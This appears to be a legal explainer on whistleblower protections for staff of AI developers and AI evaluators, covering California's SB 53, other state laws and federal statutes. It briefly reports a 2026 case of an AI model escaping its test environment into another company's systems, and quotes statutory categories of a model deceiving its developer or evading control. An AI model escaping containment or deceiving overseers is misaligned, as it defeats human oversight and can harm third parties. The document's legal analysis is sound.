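# Whistleblowing and reporting duties for staff of AI developers and of public bodies that evaluate AI

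## Who the insiders are and what whistleblower law does

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger by someone who learned of it through their work. Much of whistleblower law concerns what happens to that person afterwards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academic experts wrote for the state's governor, defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for people, generally employees, who report misconduct, fraud or illegal activity within an organisation. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, a threat or any other harm suffered for making a protected disclosure. A protected disclosure is a report that qualifies for protection under a whistleblower law because of its content, who makes it and who receives it.

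The Second Continental Congress passed the first American whistleblower law in 1778. For many years such laws recognised a right but provided no procedure for enforcing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 now covers most civil servants in the federal executive branch. More than fifty other federal statutes contain whistleblower protections, some of which cover private companies, as Katyal notes in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Technology workers have no statute of their own, but they may be able to rely on broader laws, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. A federal bill, the AI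 Whistleblower Protection Act, would specifically protect staff of AI companies. It was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

One argument for such a law is that the people who helped to create a model are often the only ones able to identify its risks, as Bullock and Arnold argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Advocates also cite the record in other industries. Ganz and Koch, in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), put the share of fraud that whistleblowers expose at 40%, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Figures on fraud are weak evidence of how often insiders would catch a dangerous capability in a model, but insiders have already reported problems with AI systems. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer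 protection agency, that the image generator Copilot Designer was producing violent content alongside images of children, as Cortese, Hong and Lin recount in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (2025).

### May, must and can

Someone who discovers a problem at work faces three legal questions: whether they may report it, whether they must report it, and whether they can bring a claim in their own name. Different rules govern each question, and the answers can differ.

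Whether a person *may* report is largely a question of protection. Whistleblower law bars employers from punishing staff for certain reports, but a person can still lose their job over a lawful report that falls outside those limits. Confidentiality agreements and secrecy laws can also forbid a disclosure or make it risky.

The 1778 resolution made reporting misconduct and fraud "the duty of all persons in the service of the United States", and of all other inhabitants too. Modern reporting duties usually fall on businesses. *The California Report* observes that incident-reporting systems typically require companies to report and only permit users and the public to do so. AI regulation has followed this pattern. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the developer to report critical safety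 incidents to the state. An engineer who knows that the company has not reported an incident does not take on the company's duty.

An individual's duty to report more often comes from their job. For example, a tester's job may include writing up failed tests. Lawyers call a report that an employee makes as part of their normal duties "duty speech". Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that a safety researcher was "merely doing their job" and so made no protected disclosure. States differ on whether that argument works. Where it does, a researcher whose job is to find dangers has less protection than a colleague from another department who reports the same danger.

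Whether a person can bring a claim depends on the remedy the statute provides, and a statute may provide none. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act prohibits retaliation but, as the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes, gives the victim no means of seeking relief. Other statutes require the claimant to go to an agency first. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal employee who alleges retaliation first complains to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates. Once the Special Counsel has closed the investigation or 120 days have passed, the employee can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes.

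A retaliation claim compensates a whistleblower for harm they suffered because they reported something. *Whistleblower Protections* (2026) explains that the False Claims Act, an 1863 law against defrauding the government, allows such claims and also lets private citizens sue over the fraud itself. A person who brings this second kind of suit, called a qui tam suit, does so on the government's behalf and can receive a share of the money recovered. Neither claim depends on the other. An engineer who loses her job after warning of a danger may have a retaliation claim even if the government lost no money, and someone with proof of fraud may be able to sue over it without having suffered retaliation.

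### The people who know

Most private-sector whistleblower statutes are written with employees in mind. At an AI developer, the employee could be a safety researcher, a red-teamer who deliberately attacks a system to find its weaknesses, or just as easily a salesperson who knows what the company has told its customers.

LawAI reports that frontier AI companies often use contractors, who are not employees, for red-teaming and safety evaluation. A contractor may therefore know as much about a failed test as any employee.

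An outside evaluator is a person or organisation, neither the developer nor a public body, that tests or audits AI systems under contract or by agreement. Someone the developer hires to run tests is therefore both a contractor and an outside evaluator. *The California Report* distinguishes evaluators who work for the developer under contract from third parties with no commercial tie to it, and values the third parties for their independence. But independent researchers need access to the model, and developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a legal safe harbour for such work. A developer can punish an outside evaluator by closing an account or declining to renew a contract. Most federal whistleblower laws apply only to employment, according to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, so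 they would not cover this kind of reprisal.

A public evaluator works for a government or public body, testing or assessing AI systems. In the United States, that body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's AI testing body. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks.

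CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. It took its present name in 2026. Its evaluators see much that the public does not. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that under the CAISI name it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. NIST also lists an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement, so a CAISSI evaluator could well know the test results of a model that another agency is about to buy.

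Staff of public evaluators may also have something to report about their own employer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, described a unit that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the unit's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money. The story does not establish either outcome or identify any suppressed finding.

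### The parts of a whistleblower law

Every whistleblower law must define whom it covers, what they may report, who may receive the report, how firmly the reporter must believe it, and what the remedy is for retaliation. A claimant generally has to meet all the conditions. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, for instance, a federal worker must hold a covered position, have made a protected disclosure, and have suffered a personnel action because of it.

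The narrowest approach covers only current employees. Many statutes add former employees, and some add applicants, interns and volunteers. In *Best Practice Whistleblower legislation Standards*, the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds goes further and recommends covering everyone who works on behalf of an organisation's mission, whether or not they are formally employed. Ganz and Koch want AI laws to explicitly cover third parties that assess critical risks, along with those parties' employees. *The California Report* notes that broader coverage might require developers to build additional reporting channels and legal frameworks for contractors and third parties.

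Whistleblower laws usually protect reports of violations of law. The Whistleblower Protection Act also covers reports of gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Because of that last category, the Act protects reports of a serious, identifiable threat even where no law is broken. The same phrase recurs in proposals for AI whistleblower protections.

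A report on a protected subject can still lose protection if it goes to the wrong recipient. Depending on the statute, the right recipient may be a manager, a regulator, an inspector general or Congress. Disclosure to the public is the most contested case. Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice protects it in cases of urgent or grave danger, but they advise against writing that protection into American AI laws because, they say, it would be unprecedented. Their claim is too sweeping as a description of federal law. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes that some statutes protect public disclosures, and that under the Whistleblower Protection Act, protection depends on the nature of the information.

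Whistleblower law usually requires reasonable belief, meaning that a person with the same knowledge could have believed the report, even if it proves wrong. Ganz and Koch describe the test as a comparison with a reasonable person of similar expertise in equivalent circumstances. This probably both helps and constrains AI staff. An experienced red-teamer can draw conclusions from a test log that would be guesswork for an outsider, but also knows when a test was badly designed and cannot reasonably ignore that. Some statutes instead require good faith, which depends on the reporter's honesty.

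The remedy may consist of reinstatement, back pay and legal fees. Its value depends on the procedure for claiming it. According to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, the time limit for a claim ranges from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act. The burden of proof matters as much, since employers rarely write down that they dismissed someone for speaking. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, the employee has to show that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the reprisal. Ganz and Koch recommend the same test for AI laws. Once the employee met it, the employer would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Many statutes do not cover some forms of reprisal, such as a defamation suit or an internal investigation that drags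 on for years without a formal sanction.

### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower law fits AI least well in the subject matter it covers. *The California Report* cites a survey of several jurisdictions, which found that many whistleblower protections centre on violations of law. A developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may create an obvious risk without breaking any law. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised the same problem in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter.

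Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose routine test shows that a new model, after some jailbreaking (prompting designed to defeat its safeguards), can plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to circumvent, releases the model and misrepresents the test results. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that fits. Before one, it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law, and whether the law protects an employee who tells a government agency in confidence and then loses their job. Bullock and Arnold were writing in 2025, and California has since made some false safety statements by large developers unlawful, but their general point that the law can take years to become clear still holds. They compare the case of Napster, a file-sharing service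 that started in 1999. Courts did not settle the legality of the services that followed it until 2005.

One solution is to protect reports of danger as such. Federal law already does this for civil servants. Railroad workers are protected when they report a hazardous safety or security condition in good faith, and Illinois protects good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers. LawAI observes that protection under such laws depends on how serious and likely the risk is, not on whether anyone broke a company policy.

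The likelihood of harm is hard to establish for AI. A test can show how often a model's safeguards fail when testers attack them. It doesn't measure who gains access to the model, what they attempt, how much the model's help adds to what they could do anyway, or how well the target defends itself, all of which also affect whether the public comes to harm. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how a government-led project to build advanced AI might be made safe, similarly argues that a "substantial and specific danger" may be difficult to prove because the nature and timing of AI risks are hard to determine in advance and experts disagree about them.

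Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) defend the standard in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They argue that federal law has used it for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. This is a good answer to the worry that the danger must be enormous, but it is less help to an employee who fears a grave harm and cannot say whether its probability is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

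Sayidali and colleagues give an example from 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. The risk beforehand may not have violated any law, while the intrusion into another company's systems is much easier to match to a statute. Laws that depend on illegality can therefore protect employees most firmly when it is too late to prevent the harm.

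*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. Employees would have to judge only whether the disclosure would lower the risk, not how large the risk is. But many disclosures about a powerful model could meet that test, including some that reveal valuable technical secrets. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees hand such secrets to competitors. They favour the approach of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects reports of substantial and specific dangers only if they go to appropriate government officials or people inside the company. They accept that reports of highly speculative future harms would probably remain unprotected.

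### A case with five insiders

Suppose a developer sells an AI model to a US government agency for $10 million. The developer says publicly that the model's safeguards passed a cyberattack test, in which testers repeatedly try to make the model help attack a computer system. But the developer's internal records show the safeguards failed in 30 of 100 runs.

Five people know about the sale, the public statement and the records. Two work for the developer, one as a safety engineer employed in California and one as a contractor. The other three work for public bodies: an evaluator at CAISSI, an evaluator at UK AISI and an official of the EU AI Office. Nobody has yet used the model in an attack, and none of the five has reported anything.

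## State laws that protect staff of AI developers

States differ on whether they protect an employee who reports a danger when the employer has broken no law. California has traditionally protected only reports of violations, while New York now protects reports of dangers as well. California's SB 53 gives some staff of AI companies a limited right to report dangers, and Illinois and Connecticut have since passed laws that closely resemble it.

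### Violations and dangers

California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. LawAI explains that it protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer has violated a law. The employee may report this to a government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not protect an engineer who believes that a model could help someone poison a city's water supply but cannot name any law that the company broke by releasing it.

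According to LawAI, Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens only one person. The section was once much narrower. An employee needed both a violation of law and a danger of that kind, whereas either is now enough. In an old decision on the case-law site Leagle, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim because the employer's alleged violations, if there were any, had not created such a danger.

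The main argument for protecting only reports of violations is certainty. An employer can check its conduct against a statute, and an agency that learns of a violation usually has some power to act on it. A report of danger may have neither advantage. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer has broken no law, so a warning to that office might not lead to any action. The argument for also protecting reports of danger is that employees can then warn of harm before it occurs.

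A legislature can also narrow the gap by making more conduct illegal. Once a misleading safety claim is unlawful, an employee can report it as a violation without having to show any danger. SB 53 uses both methods. It creates new duties for developers, and any employee may report a breach of those duties. It also lets a smaller group of employees report dangers.

### Which companies SB 53 covers

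SB 53's whistleblower chapter, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, applies only to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun training a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

On 26 January 2026 LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI large. That count is probably too low by now. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, cited a projection that by 2026 training some models would take roughly 100 times as much computing power as in 2023. The committee also called Anthropic a frontier model developer. A statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats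 on that state's law gives ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as examples of large frontier developers' products. Neither description establishes that a particular company has passed 10^26 operations.

Illinois should provide a better list of large frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, those that operate in the state must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and a state agency will publish the names of those that have filed. Until then, an engineer who has seen the training records may know better than any outsider whether their employer is a large frontier developer.

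### Who may report what

SB 53 gives its widest protection to a "covered employee". In the text that Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces, this means an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) without authorisation, and this results in death, injury or property loss;
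- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls this a high bar and argues that employees should be able to speak before harm reaches that point. Her objection partly misreads the definition, which covers employees responsible for the risk of such incidents, even if none has happened.

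The vagueness of the definition is a more serious problem. LawAI notes that it could include anyone who works on information security, since the theft of model weights can cause a loss of property. It could also cover only the safety team, or only the members of that team who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but expects that a court may have to decide.

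Section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, protects covered employees who report either a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or a catastrophic risk that creates a specific and substantial danger to people's health or safety. Other employees are protected only when they report the violation, under section 1102.5, which section 1107.1 expressly preserves for them. A salesperson, for example, is protected when reporting that the company lied about a safety test, but not when reporting that a model could kill thousands of people if the company has described the model truthfully and broken no law.

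Any employee can report a developer for violations such as failing to report a critical safety incident on time or omitting required information from a transparency report. A developer also violates the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The Assembly committee notes that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers say in these documents. This gives developers a reason to promise little. If a framework commits the company to a specific test before every release, staff can report the company for skipping it, but a vague framework gives them much less to report.

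A covered employee may report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, but this hardly matters because the US Attorney General would be a federal authority anyway. Luskin and LawAI both find it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Under section 1102.5, an employee can report a violation to any government agency, including the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Neither section expressly protects disclosure to the press.

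LawAI also criticises the external channels for lacking any confidentiality requirement. This criticism is too strong for the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which section 1107.1 allows covered employees to use. According to the Assembly committee, existing law requires the Attorney General to keep callers' identities confidential during the initial review, and SB 53 exempts whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual report on the disclosures, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

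### The internal channel and the lawsuit

Large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report dangers and violations anonymously. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share each report and its response with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing in that report.

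An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. LawAI points out that someone who sincerely believes there is a danger, but has weak evidence, can therefore properly submit an anonymous report and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and punishes them. SB 53 does not explicitly prohibit the company from trying to identify the sender. If the company opens the channel only to covered employees, it will also have fewer people to suspect.

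As under the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who sues must show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The developer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it had legitimate, independent reasons to take the same action. A poor performance review written before the report would help the developer much more than one written the week after.

The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, such as one that stops a dismissal. To get the order, she only has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The court must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins the case, the court can make the developer pay her legal fees.

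Luskin criticizes SB 53 for not specifying back pay, damages or a time limit for claims. LawAI thinks the Labor Code's existing remedies apply and that a successful whistleblower could obtain damages. Luskin also notes that California employees can already sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, without meeting SB 53's thresholds. If she is right, the limits that she concludes make SB 53 almost unusable matter less, at least for people who lose their jobs.

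The state's penalty for retaliation is small. The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, while other breaches of SB 53 can carry penalties of up to $1 million. A company with just enough revenue to qualify as a large frontier developer takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. LawAI concedes that an employee's lawsuit could still deter retaliation.

### How large the danger must be

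Section 1107 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
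- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk of exactly 50 deaths does not qualify, because the statute requires more than 50. A risk of 50 deaths and one serious injury probably would, since the definition appears to count the dead and the seriously injured together. Nobody can forecast an AI disaster to within one casualty, and the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger qualifies. The threshold, which LawAI calls unprecedented, is therefore more likely to exclude dangers that would plausibly kill ten or twenty people than those near 50.

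A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths is harder to classify. On the more natural reading, the figure of 50 refers to the size of the possible event, which 10,000 deaths easily exceeds. The probability then matters only to whether the risk is "foreseeable and material" and the danger "specific and substantial". Courts could instead multiply the probability by the number of deaths, though nothing in the definition calls for that. This risk would still exceed 50, with an expected toll of 100 deaths. But a 50% chance of 60 deaths has an expected toll of only 30, so it would fail if courts multiplied and could pass if they did not.

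The statute sets no minimum probability. Many people would consider a 1% chance of a disaster on that scale material, but an employer could argue that a danger this unlikely is not substantial, or that the employee guessed the figure. LawAI worries that this kind of uncertainty will discourage people from reporting.

Suppose instead that a model is likely to cause 300 deaths in 60 separate incidents of five deaths each. The total is six times the threshold, but no single incident comes close to it, so a covered employee could not report this as a catastrophic risk. This result depends on what counts as one incident, which section 1107 does not define. A terrorist's one-time release of an engineered virus that kills people for months looks like a single incident, but 60 poisonings by different users of the same model do not, even if one flaw in its safeguards made them all possible.

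The restrictions on the type of incident may exclude even more. LawAI points out that the definition leaves out human-directed cyberattacks of any size. An employee could report the risk that a model will shut down hospitals without human direction, but not the risk that it will help a criminal gang do so. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin objects that such activity can still be dangerous, citing the lawful atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

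### The case for a narrow law

The reasons for these limits are partly political. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that also contained whistleblower protections. The Assembly committee describes SB 53 as much narrower and lists the changes that legislators made in response to opposition, including the removal of contractors from the whistleblower chapter.

The committee also defends the three types of incident on their merits, arguing that each involves an ability that required expert knowledge before frontier models, so the law concentrates on the risks these models add. That reasoning supports some kind of list, but it does not explain why 60 deaths in one incident should count when 300 deaths across many incidents do not.

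Limiting danger reports to covered employees mainly hurts people who have good evidence but whose jobs are not covered, such as a product engineer who comes across an alarming test result. LawAI sees an advantage in the limit because reports then come from the people best placed to assess the risk. But the requirement of reasonable cause already deals with uninformed reports, since an office administrator who knows nothing about how a model works will seldom have reasonable cause to predict a catastrophe.

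According to Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, legislators cut protections for third-party evaluation organisations from the bill at the last minute. A developer can therefore use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from reporting a catastrophic risk to a regulator. Ganz and Koch also argue that the law puts too much responsibility on a few employees. Because developers do not have to report the specifics of most risks until harm has occurred, a warning may depend on one employee's willingness to risk their career.

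### Illinois, Connecticut and New York

Illinois and Connecticut both borrowed from SB 53, but they changed some of its details.

| | California | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 October 2026; internal channel due by 1 January 2027 |
| Who may report a catastrophic risk | Covered employees | Covered employees | Covered employees |
| Loss of control listed as a type of incident | Yes | Yes | No |
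| Outside bodies named as recipients | Attorney General, federal authorities | The same, plus the state's emergency management agency | None |
| Updates to the person who reported | Monthly | Monthly | "Reasonable" |
| Employee's right to sue | In the AI law | In the general whistleblower law | None in the AI law |

The most important difference between Illinois and California is Illinois's general whistleblower law, which makes the threshold of 50 casualties matter much less there. Since the start of 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* has protected employees who in good faith tell a government agency or a supervisor about a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. It therefore protects an employee outside the safety team who reports a fear that a model could kill ten people, although the AI law alone would not.

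Governor JB Pritzker signed the AI law on 6 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue under the general law, which the AI law amends to protect good-faith reports of violations of the AI law. The remedies include reinstatement, back pay with 9% interest, up to $10,000 in liquidated damages and a further $10,000 penalty payable to the employee. The AI law itself gives individuals no right to sue, the National Law Review notes, and its list of civil penalties doesn't mention retaliation. Unlike the general law's main protections, the amendment doesn't specify who must receive the report, so an employee could argue that it protects even a disclosure to a journalist, though a court might not agree.

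Some of the Illinois drafting is less helpful to staff. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so a security engineer who guards against theft has a weaker claim to be a covered employee than in California. The AI law also exempts employee reports made under its Section 30 from public records requests, but employee reports are made under Section 20. The reference to Section 30 looks like a mistake, but it leaves some doubt about whether the reports are exempt.

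Connecticut's provisions are weaker. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which became law on 27 May according to the law firm Hunton, forbids a frontier developer from adopting or enforcing a rule, policy or contract that allows it to punish a whistleblower. It does not plainly forbid the punishment itself. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) summarises the provision as a ban on disciplining or penalising staff, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as a ban on rules, policies and contracts that allow this, which is closer to the text. Few companies would put such a rule in writing, so a developer that dismisses an engineer who has given a warning might not violate the provision.

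The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. The Act preserves other legal remedies, so an employee may still be able to use Connecticut's older whistleblower statute. The Act's list of incidents also omits loss of control, but this is probably a smaller problem. If a runaway model killed more than 50 people, it would most likely do so through a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human committed it, and the Act covers both.

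The final version of New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower protections, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original version protected employees, contractors and subcontractors, but accounts differ on when legislators removed that section. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the removal among the changes in the final version, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places it in an earlier amendment. Section 740 still protects staff in New York who report dangers, and it covers a much wider range of dangers than SB 53 does. Congress could override some of these state laws, and Ganz and Koch warn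 that a federal moratorium on state AI laws would take away insiders' ability to speak up.

### The engineer and the contractor

In the case of the five insiders, the developer said publicly that its model's safeguards had passed a cyberattack test, although the safeguards had failed in 30 of 100 runs. The safety engineer works in California, so if her employer is a frontier developer, she can report the statement as a suspected breach of SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. She needs only reasonable cause, which the test records probably provide.

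The developer could reply that it had decided before the test to count anything under 40 failures as a pass. If so, its statement might be true, or at least reasonable and made in good faith. It could also argue that the test had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, because the testers were directing the model and SB 53's definition covers a cyberattack only when there is no meaningful human oversight. That argument would be much weaker if the engineer could show that the company's framework lists the test among its protections against catastrophic risk.

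Reporting the danger itself would be riskier for her. As a safety engineer she is very likely a covered employee, but the 30% failure rate in a test does not measure the chance of a disaster. The records do not show that an attack would injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and an attack that a human directs would fall outside the definition anyway. Her claim to protection is stronger if she reports the misleading statement and uses the test results as evidence.

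Section 1102.5 also protects her if she reports a suspected violation to any government agency, including the one that bought the model. It covers suspected breaches of other laws too, such as a law against deceiving a government customer. It applies even if her employer has never trained a model large enough to make it a frontier developer.

The contractor has seen the same records, but neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 protects him unless a court treats him as an employee. LawAI thinks that someone who works full-time for one company on a long-term contract could argue that he is an employee, and Ganz and Koch say that a good lawyer might get some contractors covered by SB 53. A specialist who tests models for several developers would have a much weaker case.

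His position would be better in New York, where section 740 covers contractors. In Illinois he would count as an employee unless he worked free of the developer's control, worked either outside its usual business or away from its premises, and had an independently established trade or business. A remote freelancer with other clients would probably meet all three conditions and lose the protection. If a developer in California ended such a freelancer's contract the day after he called the Attorney General, he would probably have no retaliation claim under the Labor Code.

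## Federal protection for staff of private AI companies

No federal statute gives private-sector workers a general right to warn of a danger. Staff of AI companies have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, mainly to stop companies from defrauding investors or the government. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change this, and several rival proposals in Congress overlap with it.

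### Fraud against investors

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies mainly to companies listed on American stock exchanges. It bars them from retaliating against an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, or a breach of a federal law against defrauding shareholders. She can report it to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate.

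Danger is not on that list, so an engineer at Google or Meta who warns that a model could help someone build a biological weapon has no claim under section 806 unless her report also concerns fraud. The list does include wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money through false statements sent electronically. A false claim to paying customers about a safety test could qualify. Courts disagree on whether such a fraud must also harm shareholders. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), two employees of a publicly traded research company had reported that colleagues were recording false data in a drug trial. The Labor Department's review board held that section 806 could protect them even if nobody had defrauded shareholders. That ruling helps an AI tester who reports falsified results, but courts do not have to follow it.

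A privately held developer generally falls outside section 806 unless it works for a listed company. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the section also protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. The plaintiffs worked for private firms that managed mutual funds, which had no employees of their own. The decision should protect an employee of a testing firm that a listed developer hires, and it might protect an engineer at a privately held developer that builds a model for a listed customer. The Court did not settle how far the rule extends, and the dissenters warned that it could let a babysitter sue a parent who works for a listed company. Some trial courts have since limited the rule to fraud that involves the listed company.

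The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also applies to privately held companies, since they break securities law if they lie to investors when selling shares. Legal 500 notes that the SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers over false claims about their use of AI. A developer could face similar charges if it raised money by telling investors that a model had passed a test it had failed.

Dodd-Frank, however, protects only employees who report to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior management about suspected securities violations but did not tell the SEC before the company dismissed him. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act did not protect him. SEC rules now require employees to report to the agency in writing before the retaliation occurs. An engineer at a privately held developer who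 tells only her manager that the company lied to investors could therefore be fired for it and have no Dodd-Frank claim. She would be safer if she also wrote to the SEC first, which creates a difficulty for companies that want to hear about problems before a regulator does.

Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC also pays awards to whistleblowers. If a whistleblower's original information leads to SEC sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Contractors are eligible too. In May 2023 the SEC announced an award of almost $279 million, its largest at the time. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede reports to the agency, including through confidentiality agreements. These provisions do not help someone whose evidence shows a grave danger but no securities violation.

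### Companies that sell to the government

A less well-known procurement statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, may already protect many AI workers who report dangers. It bars federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients from retaliating against an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is evidence of:

- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant;
- a gross waste of federal funds;
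- an abuse of authority relating to a federal contract or grant;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety;
- a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to a federal contract or grant.

Every item in section 4712's list except danger mentions federal money, a contract or a grant. Courts usually assume that Congress intends such differences in wording, so on its face the statute protects a report of danger that has nothing to do with the contract. The parallel statute for defence and NASA contractors, 10 U.S.C. 4701, supports this reading. Congress rewrote it in the same law that enacted section 4712, and put danger in a separate paragraph from the ones about contracts.

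The best argument for requiring a link is that employees who suffer retaliation complain to the inspector general (the internal watchdog) of the agency concerned. It would be odd for the Agriculture Department's inspector general to have to investigate a dispute over a consumer chatbot merely because the department subscribes to it. The broad reading might also protect a company's whole staff on the basis of a tiny contract. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to offer ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year.

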